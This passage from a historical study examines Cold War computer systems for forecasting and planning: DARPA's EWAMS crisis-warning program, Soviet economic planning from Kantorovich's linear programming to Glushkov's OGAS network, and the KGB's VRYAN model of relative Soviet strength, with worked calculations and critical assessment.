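The coders also ignored motives. In January 1977 the British diplomat Ivor Richard was chairing talks on ending white minority rule in Rhodesia. He warned three times in six days that it would be disastrous if the talks collapsed, and the British foreign secretary issued two more warnings over the next two days. The coders recorded all five as conflictual acts by Britain toward Rhodesia, although Richard was trying to mediate. When Britain and the United States issued a joint warning that September,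 the coders entered it once for each country, so a user who grouped the two countries together would have counted it twice.

### From a count to a probability

DARPA's contractors began writing the software in mid-1976. The first demonstration version covered nine countries and four past crises. By late 1978 the system held about 110,000 events and could track 183 countries and other political actors. It ran on a PDP-11/70 minicomputer. Users connected to it over a telephone line from a terminal that could draw graphs.

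A user chose a time period and either two countries or a country and a region. Results came back in five seconds to two minutes, whereas users of an IBM 7090 had waited hours or days for a printout.

The program calculated five indicators for each pair. Three were simple counts of all events, cooperative events and conflictual events. The fourth, "tension," measured how far conflict outweighed cooperation, and in the manual's example it is close to the percentage of events that were conflictual, though not identical to it. The fifth, "uncertainty," measured how widely the events were spread over the 22 categories. If *p* is each category's share of the events, the manual's figures match this formula from information theory:

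uncertainty = −(sum of *p* × log *p*) ÷ log 22

The result is 0 if every event falls into the same category and 1 if the events are spread evenly across all categories. For the 63 Soviet acts it is 0.61.

Next, the program compared each count with what was normal for that pair, using a z-score. This is the difference between the count and the average, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the count usually varies. In June 1978 the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged 32 conflictual events. The figures that Andriole and Daly published imply an average of about 9.1 a month and a standard deviation of about 7.7, so the calculation is

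z = (32 − 9.1) ÷ 7.7 = 2.97

The screen displayed 2.98, and the small difference comes from rounding.

The last step converted the z-score into a probability by comparing it with scores from the months before 27 earlier crises. In the example that Andriole and Daly give, a crisis had followed within 30 days in three-quarters of the past cases in which conflict scored between 8 and 11. A new score in that range would therefore produce a probability of 0.75. In practice, scores fell into bands, each with its own probability, as these months of U.S.-Soviet relations show:

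| Month | Conflictual events | z-score | Displayed probability of crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1977 | 6 | −0.40 | 10% |
| March 1978 | 14 | 0.64 | 18% |
| May 1978 | 21 | 1.56 | 23% |
| June 1978 | 32 | 2.98 | 48% |
| September 1978 | 3 | −0.83 | 10% |

### Were the probabilities any good?

These probabilities look much too high. Even a quieter month than usual was given a 10 percent chance of crisis, and at that rate there would be more than one U.S.-Soviet crisis a year. The twelve monthly figures from October 1977 to September 1978 add up to 2.2 expected crises. If the months were independent, the chance of a year without a crisis would have been about 7 percent. The two governments quarreled that year over Africa and the trials of Soviet dissidents, but they had no military confrontation.

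The 10 percent minimum is implausible for almost any pair of countries, although a looser definition of "crisis" would make the figures look better and a single year is too little evidence to be sure. The minimum may have come from studying countries already known to have had crises, which would make crises seem far more common than they are.

The indicators could also give conflicting results. In April 1978, when Secretary of State Cyrus Vance went to Moscow for arms talks, the program counted 49 cooperative events between the superpowers and only 11 conflictual ones. The conflict indicator put the probability of a crisis at 18 percent. The indicator for total activity put it at 40 percent because the month had been so busy. The program counted events without accounting for why they happened, so a burst of diplomacy could raise its estimate of the chance of a crisis.

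The manual used the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 as its main demonstration of warning. Davies and Bell used the program to calculate monthly probabilities for Soviet relations with Eastern Europe that year. The probability rose from 23 percent in March to 65 percent in May, fell back to 23 percent in June, and reached 80 percent in July, the month before the invasion.

An analyst who had seen the July figure at the time might have paid closer attention to Prague. But the demonstration was retrodiction, since the user already knew which region and year to choose and the probabilities came from tests on past crises. A real analyst in 1978 had more than 16,000 possible pairs to watch, and the program calculated nothing until someone asked about one of them. Many pairs rarely appeared in the news. If two countries averaged one event every ten months, two events in the same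 month would produce a z-score of about 6.

A fair test would have run the program every month on many pairs of countries, recorded its forecasts in advance, and counted the hits, misses and false alarms. The builders knew this, and Hopple includes a chart that lists all three rates as part of evaluating the system. But when Andriole and Daly criticized the old process for its 54 percent hit rate, they gave no hit rate for EWAMS. Even that figure would have meant little by itself, because crises are so rare.

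Hopple's team also coded the events leading up to Pearl Harbor, the German invasion of the Soviet Union, the Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis. All four ended in a crisis or a war, so there were no peaceful cases among them for comparison. Project Camelot's selection of 21 internal wars had the same weakness.

### Iran

The Iranian revolution took place while DARPA was developing the system. When Davies and Bell's manual appeared in November 1978, strikes had already crippled Iran's oil industry, and the shah's government fell three months later. It is unclear whether anyone ran the program on Iran, but its design made a useful warning unlikely. EWAMS counted governments' actions toward each other, and the American and Iranian governments were allies, so their dealings could have looked cooperative even while crowds in Tehran were bringing down the shah's government.

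DARPA understood the gap and planned to add economic and domestic indicators. Hopple led this work, and his team had assembled data on unrest, economic performance and leaders' values for 77 countries. The data covered 1966 to 1975, so they too would have missed the start of the revolution.

The seizure of the American embassy in November 1979 was closer to the kind of event EWAMS was meant to anticipate, because by then the two governments were openly at odds. But the decision that provoked it, to admit the shah to the United States for medical treatment, came only 13 days earlier. The program offered probabilities only for monthly counts, so there would have been little or no time for a warning.

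### The trouble with one newspaper

A count of newspaper reports depends on what the newspaper covers as well as on what happens. Editors in New York gave more space to Moscow than to most African capitals, so a lack of reports could mean that nothing had happened or that no reporter was there. Harry Eckstein's list of supposedly peaceful countries, compiled from the *Times* index, had the same problem.

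Comparing each pair of countries with its own past helps with this, since a country that always gets little coverage has a low normal level, but it does not help when coverage changes. A strike stopped publication of the *Times* from August 10, 1978, until early November. In Andriole and Daly's table, U.S.-Soviet events fall from 36 in July to 12 in August and 11 in September, the two lowest figures of the year. The coders evidently had another source for those weeks, since the TASS complaint dates from September, but the strike may explain much of the drop. The program treated the drop as a sign of unusually calm relations and gave a 10 percent probability of crisis.

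McClelland had developed another indicator that should have been less affected by the missing newspaper. It compared a country's share of all events recorded worldwide in a week with its ten-year average share. If the total falls because the newspaper is missing, each country's share can stay about the same. Hopple reports that McClelland had found the indicator an effective warning sign, though a change in which countries the coders' sources covered could still distort it.

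Indicators based on newspaper reports could not include what governments kept secret. The Soviet Union moved missiles to Cuba in 1962 while publicly denying that it was sending offensive weapons, and the American public learned of them only when President Kennedy announced their discovery. A government planning a surprise has good reason to act normally in public, just as guerrillas preparing for the Tet offensive had reason to keep the villages quiet.

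### Who used it, and why it faded

EWAMS was intended for intelligence analysts, especially those at the National Military Intelligence Center, the Defense Intelligence Agency's watch center in the Pentagon. Davies and Bell reported "extensive interaction" with the center's staff in 1977, but still called them potential users. Their manual and the 1979 magazine article describe demonstrations and planned improvements, but no decisions that officials based on a forecast.

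The clearest link between EWAMS and the White House is Richard Beal, a specialist in event data who had written about monitoring threats in 1976. He joined the Reagan administration and ran a new computerized crisis center for the National Security Council staff, but his appointment isn't evidence that anyone in the White House relied on EWAMS probabilities.

The project ended in the early 1980s, and the wider field declined with it. Schrodt and Gerner, who later built their own event-data systems, describe early-warning research as "moribund for about a decade" after the late 1970s.

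The reasons are not well documented, but the system had an obvious practical weakness. To keep the forecasts current, people had to read the news and code about 24 events every day. DARPA's job was to develop technology and hand it over, so another agency would have had to take on this expense permanently, without good evidence that the warnings worked. *DARPA program to develop computer system to forecast wars* (Keller, 2007) reports that DARPA returned to the idea in 2007, when it asked industry for help with an Integrated Crisis Early Warning System.

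### Did correlation replace explanation?

The historian Joy Rohde sees EWAMS as a well-intentioned project that produced the wrong kind of machine. Her article *Pax Technologica* places it in a period of anxiety about declining American power and doubts about human reasoning. Its designers hoped that computers could make up for the limits of that reasoning. According to the Ford School's 2018 summary of the article, she concludes that the social scientists' "computational zeal overshadowed their commitment to human agency."

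In *People of the Machine*, Rohde extends the argument to a series of Cold War systems. Their builders wanted to help analysts think, but the Defense Department became more involved after Vietnam, and the resulting systems predicted events from correlations instead of helping analysts understand their causes. She thinks the systems damaged democracy and set a pattern that institutions still follow.

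Andriole and Daly wrote that such systems "cannot and should not eliminate human judgment." The builders wanted to give an overworked analyst a consistent record and a quick way to search it. With a few keystrokes, he could go from a high probability to short descriptions of the events behind it and decide whether they mattered. In the April 1978 example, he would have found that the alarming burst of activity was mostly diplomacy. This search function was probably the most useful part of EWAMS, and it did not depend on the probabilities being right.

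Correlation is also a reasonable basis for some warnings. A smoke detector goes off for burning toast as well as for a burning house, but it is useful because the owner can go and look. EWAMS could be useful in the same way if officials responded to an alarm only by reading the cables more closely. But correlation is not a sufficient basis for choosing a policy. An official who saw the 48 percent for June 1978 would not have known whether to reassure Moscow or threaten it, and the wrong choice might have made a crisis more likely.

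Rohde's description fits the planned system better than the one DARPA built. In the 1979 version, the analyst decided which countries to examine. Andriole and Daly wanted an "intelligent" version that would produce its own list of the tensest pairs and look up precedents for them. A high probability for the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia, for instance, would automatically bring up the 1968 invasion. The program would then have influenced which countries an analyst worried about and which past crisis he had in mind.

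Her broader claim about democracy is harder to support from this case, since it's not clear that EWAMS changed any decision. Some people in the program were also still looking for causes. Hopple's project tried to model how unrest at home and conflict abroad affect each other, and surveyed existing theories of crisis for something the warning system could use. Hopple found some progress but no genuine theory, and called the field "theoretically primitive."

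## Soviet computer planning

Soviet computer planners wanted to calculate what the whole economy should produce and then make it produce that, whereas DARPA designed its warning system only to alert officials to trouble and left the response to them. From 1959 the Soviet planners proposed national networks of computing centers, but in 1970 the country's leaders approved only a reduced version.

A Soviet planner who set the next year's steel output was also forecasting behavior, because the plan worked only if people responded as the planner expected. Ministries had to pass on the orders, factory managers had to tell the truth about what their machines could do, and shoppers had to want the goods. A plan could also change the behavior it relied on. Managers earned bonuses for meeting their targets, but a manager who beat this year's target could expect a higher one next year, so he had good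 reason not to beat it by much.

### Balancing supply and demand by hand

Gosplan, the state planning committee, drew up a "material balance" for each of about 2,000 important products. Each balance listed the product's expected sources (production, imports and stocks) on one side and its expected uses on the other. In a hypothetical case, planners might expect 93 million tons of steel from all sources, while machine builders, railroads and other users needed 98 million. The planners would have to find 5 million more tons or cut someone's share.

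Making more steel upsets other balances. Suppose each ton of steel takes 0.8 tons of coal, and mining each ton of coal uses up 0.25 tons of steel in equipment (also an invented figure, and far too high). Making the missing 5 million tons of steel takes another 4 million tons of coal. Mining that coal uses up another million tons of steel, which takes more coal to make, and so on. In total, the mills have to make 6.25 million extra tons of steel to deliver the missing 5 million.

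A clerk can balance a plan for two products in minutes, but with 2,000 products, each depending on many others, Gosplan had time for only a few rounds of correction. Planners often dealt with the remaining shortages by cutting deliveries to low-priority users, such as makers of consumer goods, or by assuming that factories would manage with less material than before. Even a balanced plan could be a poor one, because the method did not compare it with any alternative.

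### Kantorovich's machines

The mathematics for making that comparison came from a problem at a plywood factory. In 1937 engineers asked Leonid Kantorovich, a young professor in Leningrad, how to divide five kinds of wood among eight peeling machines to get the most output in fixed proportions. *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (Kantorovich, 1960), a translation of his 1939 report, explains that the usual approach could mean solving millions of systems of equations. Kantorovich found a much shorter method. The field is now called linear programming, and it finds the best use of limited resources when all relations are proportional.

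Gardner (1990), in *L. V. Kantorovich*, illustrates it with two machines and two products, here called A and B. The factory wants equal numbers of each, and in a full day the machines can make:

| | Only A | Only B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Machine 2 | 20 | 40 |

If each machine makes A and B in equal numbers, the factory gets about 18 complete sets a day. But machine 2 can make two Bs in the time it takes to make one A, while machine 1 can make only one. Machine 1 should therefore make only A. If machine 2 then spends half the day on each product, the factory makes 20 As and 20 Bs, or 20 sets.

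The solution also yields "shadow prices," the value of one more unit of each resource. The factory can find them by adding a machine and working out the best plan again:

| | Sets per day | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original machines | 20 | |
| One more machine 1 | 26⅔ | 6⅔ |
| One more machine 2 | 33⅓ | 13⅓ |

Another machine 2 is worth twice as much to this factory as another machine 1, and a planner with a machine to allocate can use such shadow prices to decide where it should go. The products also have shadow prices, and here one A is worth two Bs.

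Official prices that differ from these can cause serious waste. Suppose the state pays the same for A and B, and each machine has a manager who maximizes the value of his output. The manager of machine 2 will make 40 Bs. Even if machine 1 makes only As, the factory ends up with 10 sets and 30 useless Bs. The right prices don't fully solve the problem. If an A is worth two Bs, machine 2's output has the same value whichever product it makes, so someone still has to tell its manager how much time to spend on each.

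In Kantorovich's own example, his method raised the output of seven machines from 77 sets to 86 with no new equipment. Gardner credits him with proving that such prices exist, but not with a procedure guaranteed to find them. Van de Panne and Rahnama give him more credit, showing in *The First Algorithm for Linear Programming* that his method is equivalent to a form of the simplex method, the standard procedure that the American mathematician George Dantzig devised in the 1940s.

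Kantorovich wrote to Gosplan to suggest reforming prices, and Gosplan replied that no reform was necessary. The reply was mild for the time, since Stalin had sent several leading economists to prison camps. Kantorovich gave up economics in 1943 as too dangerous and could not publish his main book on planning until 1959.

Gardner also retells a story about a Leningrad railroad-car plant that used the method to cut sheet metal and halved its scrap. Nearby steel mills had been counting on that scrap, and Party officials summoned Kantorovich to answer for sabotage. The military rescued him because it needed him for its atomic program. Although the charge was absurd, the improvement in one factory had disrupted the plans of others, which was a reason to want a model of the whole economy.

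### From Kitov's network to OGAS

Anatoly Kitov, an army colonel who specialized in computing, proposed in a 1959 report that the military and the economy share a computer network. According to Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, the army would build underground computer centers for use in war, and economists would use their spare capacity in peacetime. Military leaders did not want civilians using their computers, and Kitov had also sharply criticized the Defense Ministry's record on computing. According to Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, the Party expelled him over the report and he lost his post.

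Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, took up the idea on a larger scale. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. Soviet critics had attacked it in the early 1950s as a "pseudo-science," but the Party's 1961 program listed it among the sciences that would help build communism. In November 1962 Alexei Kosygin, then a deputy premier, asked Glushkov to design a computer system for managing the economy. The next year Glushkov visited about a hundred factories, mines and farms to see how managers worked.

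Glushkov's plan became known as OGAS, from the Russian for "all-state automated system." Large computer centers in the main industrial cities would exchange data over high-capacity lines, and smaller centers would collect it from enterprises. Authorized users would be able to look up any figure from anywhere in the network. Glushkov also designed mathematical models for managing the economy and proposed replacing cash with electronic money, but he dropped that proposal when the president of the Academy of Sciences warned that it would cause controversy.

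Malinovsky, a colleague, published the account of the project that Glushkov dictated to his daughter shortly before he died in January 1982. It gives these figures:

| | Glushkov's plan |
|---|---|
| Large computing centers | about 100 |
| Smaller centers | about 20,000 |
| Cost | 20 billion rubles, mostly over 15 years |
| First five years | 5 billion spent, more than 5 billion gained |
| After 15 years | at least 100 billion gained |

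The project was affordable, at less than 1 percent of mid-1960s national income a year for 15 years. Equipment was a bigger obstacle, because the country had only about 5,500 computers in 1970. Glushkov told Kosygin that the project would be harder than the space and nuclear programs combined.

There was little evidence for the promised gains, since nobody had tried the system in even one region. According to Malinovsky, Glushkov expected the economy to at least double once OGAS was complete. Soviet national income nearly doubled without OGAS between 1965 and 1975, according to official figures, which overstated growth.

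### Eight years of review

A government commission removed the economic models from the plan in 1964 and kept only the network. Officials then burned the models because they were secret, and Glushkov's institute could not keep a copy. Vadim Starovsky, head of the Central Statistical Administration, argued that Lenin himself had founded the agency and that it was coping well. The government gave him the project to revise.

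His staff spent two years counting the documents that passed through remote offices in Arkhangelsk and in Nukus, in Central Asia. They concluded that the computers there would have to perform 2,000 operations a second. Glushkov thought this figure ridiculously low, with reason, since the first UNIVAC had been nearly that fast in 1951. The study measured the work of processing existing reports, but planners also needed to know whether better information would lead to better decisions.

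Another commission rejected Starovsky's version, and the project went to Gosplan. By 1968 Gosplan had proposed that each ministry build its own system and that the systems be linked later.

Soviet leaders became interested again when they learned of ARPANET, the computer network that ARPA opened in 1969 and a forerunner of the internet. On October 1, 1970, Glushkov presented OGAS to the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee. Neither Kosygin, by then premier, nor the Party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, attended. Glushkov wanted a powerful new state committee to run the project. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, replied with a story about a poultry farm in Minsk, where a computer played music when a hen laid an egg and switched the lights on and off. He suggested automating all the country's poultry farms before thinking about a national system.

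The Politburo approved a network of computing centers but not the economic models, and placed the network under a department of an existing committee. Mikhail Suslov, who was presiding, conceded that it might be a mistake not to accept the whole project, but he thought it too revolutionary to carry out at the time. Glushkov warned that the economy's problems would force the Politburo to return to the question later in the decade.

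### What the ministries built

Factories got their own computers. Glushkov's institute had designed management systems for a television factory in Lviv and a radio plant in Kuntsevo, near Moscow, and he obtained orders that 600 systems in nine ministries should follow the Kuntsevo design. Glushkov admits in *Memoires of Victor Glushkov* that most of the ministries complied only formally, attaching the name "Kuntsevo" to systems they had already developed and didn't want to give up. The main exception was the Ministry of Machine Building, which had started late and had few existing systems to give up. It installed at least 50 systems at large plants.

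These systems could help a factory schedule its work and track its parts, but they weren't designed to work together. Some leaders saw little point in using them even within a single factory. Andrei Kirilenko, a senior Party secretary, told Glushkov that a speech to the workers could raise a plant's output by 5 percent, which was "much better than your two percent."

### The optimal planning scheme

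The Central Economic Mathematical Institute, founded in Moscow in 1963 under Nikolai Fedorenko, became the center of a school of economists who built on Kantorovich's work and wanted to run the economy by optimal plans and the corresponding prices. Under this scheme, planners would not need to know every machine in the country, because they could announce prices, see how enterprises responded and then adjust.

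Suppose the planners in the two-machine example start with prices of 5 for A and 3 for B. The manager of machine 1 makes 10 As. The manager of machine 2 can earn 100 from A or 120 from B, so he makes 40 Bs. The planners see too few As and raise the price of A to 6. Machine 2 now earns 120 from either product, and the planners can ask its manager to split the day. They have found the best plan without a table of what each machine can do.

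The institute had little chance to try this on a real economy. Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) reports that it had no building of its own until the mid-1970s and no computer until 1967, when it received a slow, unreliable Ural-14B and installed it in a local high school. Its first network linked that machine to a better one at its Leningrad branch.

The economists asked the Defense Ministry to open its own network to civilian use. An official replied that the ministry was getting all the money it asked for, that their institute was getting none, and that "if we cooperate, neither of us will get any money." The institute gave up on the national information system and concentrated on models that its staff could work out on paper.

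### The scare in Washington

American intelligence took the public claims about Soviet cybernetics much more seriously than most Soviet officials did. The CIA set up a special branch to study the threat. On October 15, 1962, its head, John Ford, was briefing Robert Kennedy and other officials at Robert McNamara's house when news of the Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted him. During the missile crisis, the White House adviser Arthur Schlesinger warned Robert Kennedy that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have whole industries run by self-teaching computers, and that "we are finished" if America continued to neglect cybernetics.

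President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to have experts look into Soviet computer planning. The economist Kenneth Arrow, who served on the panel, thought Soviet mathematical planning was no more than the operations research American corporations already did. He noted that the Soviets collected a great deal of economic data but that nobody had worked out how to use it well. Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964 and could find only one modern automated plant, which bottled champagne.

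The warnings continued anyway. In a 1966 report, the CIA identified 350 computer centers that "might become nodes" in a national network, but it had mistaken what Soviet scientists hoped for with government policy. According to Baltic Worlds, these centers rarely had more than one machine and were not connected to one another.

### Could any computer have done it?

The computing a plan requires depends mostly on how many products it covers. The economist Alec Nove put the number of distinct Soviet products at about 12 million, counting each size of shoe and type of ball bearing. To balance a plan exactly, planners have to solve one equation per product, and the standard method takes about (2/3)n³ operations for n equations. The BESM-6, the best Soviet computer of the late 1960s, performed about a million operations a second. The fastest machines of the 2020s perform about a billion billion.

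| Products | Operations | BESM-6 | Fastest machines of the 2020s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5 billion | 1.5 hours | under a second |
| 50,000 | 83 trillion | 2.6 years | under a second |
| 12 million | 1.2 billion trillion | 37 million years | 19 minutes |

These estimates are too high, because most products are not used directly in making one another. If each product uses only 100 others directly, there are 1.2 billion figures to process. Fifty rounds of successive correction, much like the ones Gosplan did by hand, would take about 120 billion operations. A BESM-6 could have done that much arithmetic in a day and a half, though it would have spent far longer moving data to and from tape.

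But this only balances a plan. Finding the best one requires comparing different ways to make each product, and a useful plan must also specify where and when to make it. Fedorenko reportedly joked that a complete and fully balanced plan for the next year might be ready in 30,000 years.

Limited computing power therefore made a detailed optimal plan for everything impossible, but it does not explain why Gosplan could not have used a computer to balance its 2,000 main products, or why the government did not build even a modest network. Peters (2016), in *The Soviet Internet*, rejects technical backwardness as an explanation for the missing civilian network because the Soviet military had working networks.

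### False reports

A faster computer would still have depended on what factories reported. If the manager of machine 2 claims it can make only 10 As or 20 Bs a day, half the true figures, the best plan based on the reported figures produces 13⅓ sets instead of 20. The calculation is correct, but the factory loses a third of its output, and the manager can meet his target in half a day.

A manager can still give misleading answers under the price-adjusting scheme if he expects them to affect his next target. Gardner notes that Kantorovich's school never dealt with the information problems that plagued Soviet planning.

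American advisers in Vietnam had a similar problem with the district chiefs they relied on. The problem was worse in the Soviet Union because nearly everyone who supplied figures had a target to meet. In the late 1970s, officials in Uzbekistan reported huge quantities of cotton that nobody had grown, and the state paid for it. Bad economic figures could also mislead anyone who used them to judge the country's strength, including the KGB.

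OGAS might have helped detect some kinds of fraud. If a mill reports shipping 100 tons and its customer reports receiving 90, anyone who can see both figures will notice the discrepancy. But no customer knows how much a machine could have made if its manager had tried harder.

### The best plan for whom?

The plywood engineers told Kantorovich what proportions they wanted. Nobody could specify proportions for the whole Soviet economy, because that would have meant stating how many apartments, tanks and tractors the country should have, and how much people should give up now for later growth.

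The choice of goal affects every price in the plan. In the two-machine factory, machine 2 is worth twice as much as machine 1 if the goal is equal numbers of A and B, and four times as much if the goal is ten Bs for every A. An economist who calculates shadow prices without an agreed goal is therefore choosing the goal himself.

Soviet economists debated several goals for planning, but the leaders had little reason to commit to a formula for one. Without a formula, Brezhnev could promise more meat to one audience and more missiles to another. A published formula would also have shown how much consumption the leaders were willing to sacrifice for defense, and military spending was secret.

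### The fight over information

Most historians blame the bureaucracy for the Soviet Union's failure to build a national computer network. Gerovitch, in an article whose abstract appears in P2P Foundation's *Why the Soviet Union Did Not Build a Nationwide Computer Network*, emphasizes the link between information and power and the politics behind seemingly technical proposals. An agency that controlled its own figures could decide what its superiors learned. In Gerovitch's view, agencies delayed reform with endless reviews and reorganizations until the network no longer had a clear purpose.

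Peters puts more weight on infighting and unregulated competition among institutions. He argues that the first civilian networks came from capitalists who cooperated rather than socialists who competed. A review on Furtherfield, an arts website, calls this thesis specious and says his book has too little about how OGAS would have worked.

Events fit the bureaucratic explanation well. Starovsky defended his agency's control of statistics, and the Defense Ministry protected its budget. Garbuzov reportedly turned Kosygin against Glushkov's new committee by telling him that the Party would use it to check up on his decisions. Much of this account comes from Glushkov and Fedorenko, who were both on the losing side, and Glushkov also blamed the CIA for spreading disinformation. Not all of Glushkov's opponents were protecting their positions, however. Economists who favored giving factories more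 freedom had reason to fear that OGAS would strengthen central control, and they argued that their own reform would cost only the paper for the decree.

Bureaucratic rivalry explains why the Soviet Union didn't build the network, but it doesn't show that planning would have improved if the ministries had cooperated. The reviewer's complaint matters here because officials burned the part of the plan that might have shown whether it would.

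### Knowledge that nobody reports

The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek gave a reason to expect planning to fail even if managers were honest. In a 1945 essay, he argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among people who know their own circumstances. A foreman may know that one machine jams in damp weather, or that a certain customer would accept a thinner sheet. He doesn't report this because nobody asks, and it may no longer be true by the time a planner finds out. In a market he can act on it himself, and he can learn from prices what other people need without knowing why they need it.

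The Polish economist Oskar Lange had replied to earlier versions of this argument that planners could find prices by trial and error, as the planners in the two-machine example do. In the 1960s he added that a computer could do this faster than a market. His reply works for existing products that planners can describe exactly. It is weaker for new products and for those whose quality can fall without changing the figures.

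Soviet experience supports a moderate form of Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge. The state planned its economy for some sixty years, built a huge steel industry and put the first person into space, so scattered knowledge did not make planning impossible. The results were worst for goods such as clothing, where local taste and quality matter most. But consumer goods also had the lowest priority, and bonuses rewarded quantity, so it is hard to say how much each cause contributed.

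### The reply that nobody tried it

Glushkov's admirers are right that no one tested OGAS. Malinovsky believes it might have saved the Soviet economy and notes that Glushkov correctly predicted serious trouble by the late 1970s. That prediction does not show that OGAS would have worked, since many economists who wanted more markets also expected trouble.

The closest thing to a trial was the order for 600 factory systems to follow the Kuntsevo design. Although the order had official backing and covered only factory management, most ministries complied in name only. A decree ordering them to hand over all their data would probably have fared no better. A fair test would have started small, perhaps by introducing the full system in one region, comparing that region with a similar one and publishing the results. Neither Glushkov's plan nor Starovsky's study included such a test.

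In 1993 the computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell argued in *Towards a New Socialism* that computers had become fast enough to plan a whole economy in detail. Three years earlier, Gardner had written that no machine could store and process the data for a detailed optimal plan. The arithmetic in the table supports Cockshott and Cottrell, at least for balancing a plan. Optimization is still harder when resources come in large units, such as steel mills, because Kantorovich's proof assumes that resources can be divided freely.

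Modern data collection also reduces the need to trust managers. A store's scanners record every sale, and sensors can show whether a machine is running. But these data cannot show what the machine could have produced under a better manager, or how people would respond to a product that doesn't exist yet. A computer also cannot determine how much a country should spend on its army.

### Forecasting a society with a fixed future

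Soviet researchers also tried to forecast how society would change. The Party had already made the most famous forecast in its 1961 program, promising that Soviet production per person would overtake America's by 1970 and that the country would largely achieve communism by 1980.

Eglė Rindzevičiūtė, a scholar of Soviet governance, has studied the forecasting movement of the 1960s in *A Struggle for the Soviet Future* (2016). One of its leaders was Igor Bestuzhev-Lada, who ran research on social forecasting at the Academy of Sciences' new sociology institute in Moscow. He distinguished exploratory forecasts, which identify the problems that will arise if current trends continue, from normative forecasts, which start with a desired result and work back to the measures needed to reach it.

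If families in a city have an average of 1.5 children, an exploratory forecast might show schools emptying and factories running short of workers twenty years later. A normative forecast might start from an average of 2.1 children and estimate how many apartments and nursery places that would require.

Bestuzhev-Lada did not think such forecasts should be judged mainly by whether they came true, because officials who heeded a warning could prevent the problem. This is reasonable, but it can excuse any failed forecast. To tell a useful warning from a false alarm, someone has to record what officials did in response and compare the results with those in places where officials did nothing.

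The Party let forecasters discuss problems on the way to communism but not whether the country would get there. They also could not ask publicly whether the Party would stay in power or the Soviet republics would stay together. Officials denounced Western "futurology" as bourgeois ideology. In the early 1970s the Party replaced the institute's director, and many of the institute's best-known sociologists left. Bestuzhev-Lada stayed and studied safer subjects, such as family life and leisure.

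Rindzevičiūtė considers Soviet forecasting more than decoration for the plan. Forecasters treated the future as uncertain and pressed for information that agencies wanted to keep to themselves, often without success. When infant mortality rose in the early 1970s, the government stopped publishing the figures.

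## The KGB's computer model of a surprise attack

In 1979 the KGB began running a computer model that compared the overall strength of the Soviet Union with that of the United States. Gosplan, the state planning agency, supplied some of the data. The KGB called the model VRYAN, from the Russian initials for "surprise nuclear missile attack," and used it to judge when the Soviet Union might be weak enough to tempt the United States to strike first.

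In 1981 the KGB also ordered its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing an attack. Historians usually call this effort RYaN, without the V for "surprise." American intelligence used the name VRYAN for both, and many later accounts run them together, although they worked quite differently:

| | VRYAN, the computer model | RYaN, the intelligence effort |
|---|---|---|
| Began | 1979 | 1981 |
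| Question | How strong is the Soviet Union compared with the United States? | Is the West preparing to attack? |
| Material | 40,000 weighted pieces of data | Reports from officers and agents abroad |
| Product | A single rating, reported monthly | Lists of suspicious signs |

### A rating for the Soviet Union

Nearly everything outsiders know about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The Board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. The US government released the report in 2015 with many passages blacked out.

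According to the Board, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s to track the correlation of forces, the Soviet term for the military, economic and political balance between two sides. The KGB reportedly told the Politburo that it could no longer assess this balance without a computer. Military and economic specialists built the model around the factors they thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and Gosplan supplied secret figures on the state budget, the labor force, natural resources and currency reserves.

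The KGB set the combined power of the United States at 100 and rated the Soviet Union against it:

| Soviet rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The actual rating by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold |

Some KGB officers had at first expected technical progress to raise the rating, but it fell, reaching 45 by 1984. If it went below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security.

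The next sentence of the Board's report mentions the Soviet Union launching a preemptive attack within a few weeks of the rating falling below 40. Censors removed the sentence's opening words, so it could describe a plan, a rumor or one informant's opinion. The Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made any contingency plans based on the model.

### How weakness became a warning

KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. This assumption let them measure the danger of an attack without measuring American intentions.

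A model with three factors instead of 40,000 shows how this works. The numbers are invented, and each Soviet figure is a percentage of the American one:

| | Weight | First year | Fifth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic output | 50% | 50 | 40 |
| Armed forces | 30% | 90 | 75 |
| Science and technology | 20% | 40 | 25 |
| **Soviet rating** | | **60** | **47.5** |

The first rating is 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.2 × 40, or 60, which the KGB would have considered safe. Over the next four years, nothing changes in the Soviet Union, while the American economy grows by 25 percent, its armed forces by 20 percent and its technology by 60 percent. The Soviet rating drops to 47.5. Much of the drop comes from Americans making more cars and better computers. The rating would be the same whether the president was planning a war or hoping to negotiate disarmament.

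The result also depends heavily on the weights. If the analysts keep the same facts but give technology 40 percent and the armed forces only 10, the rating in the fifth year is 37.5. That is below the critical threshold, so the KGB would have warned the Politburo that the country was no longer secure. If the analysts instead give the armed forces 50 percent and the economy 30, the rating is 54.5.

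Like RAND, the KGB had no past wars between nuclear powers to learn from, but it could have checked its main assumption against history. In the late 1940s, only the United States had atomic bombs, and much of the Soviet Union was in ruins. The Soviet rating would almost certainly have been far below 40, yet the United States did not attack. Japan did attack the United States in 1941, even though the American economy was much larger and a similar model in Washington would have rated the country safe from Japan.

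VRYAN's builders apparently made one assumption about American leaders and did not change it. RAND at least gave its two Ivans different views of American intentions, and EWAMS counted what governments had recently done to each other.

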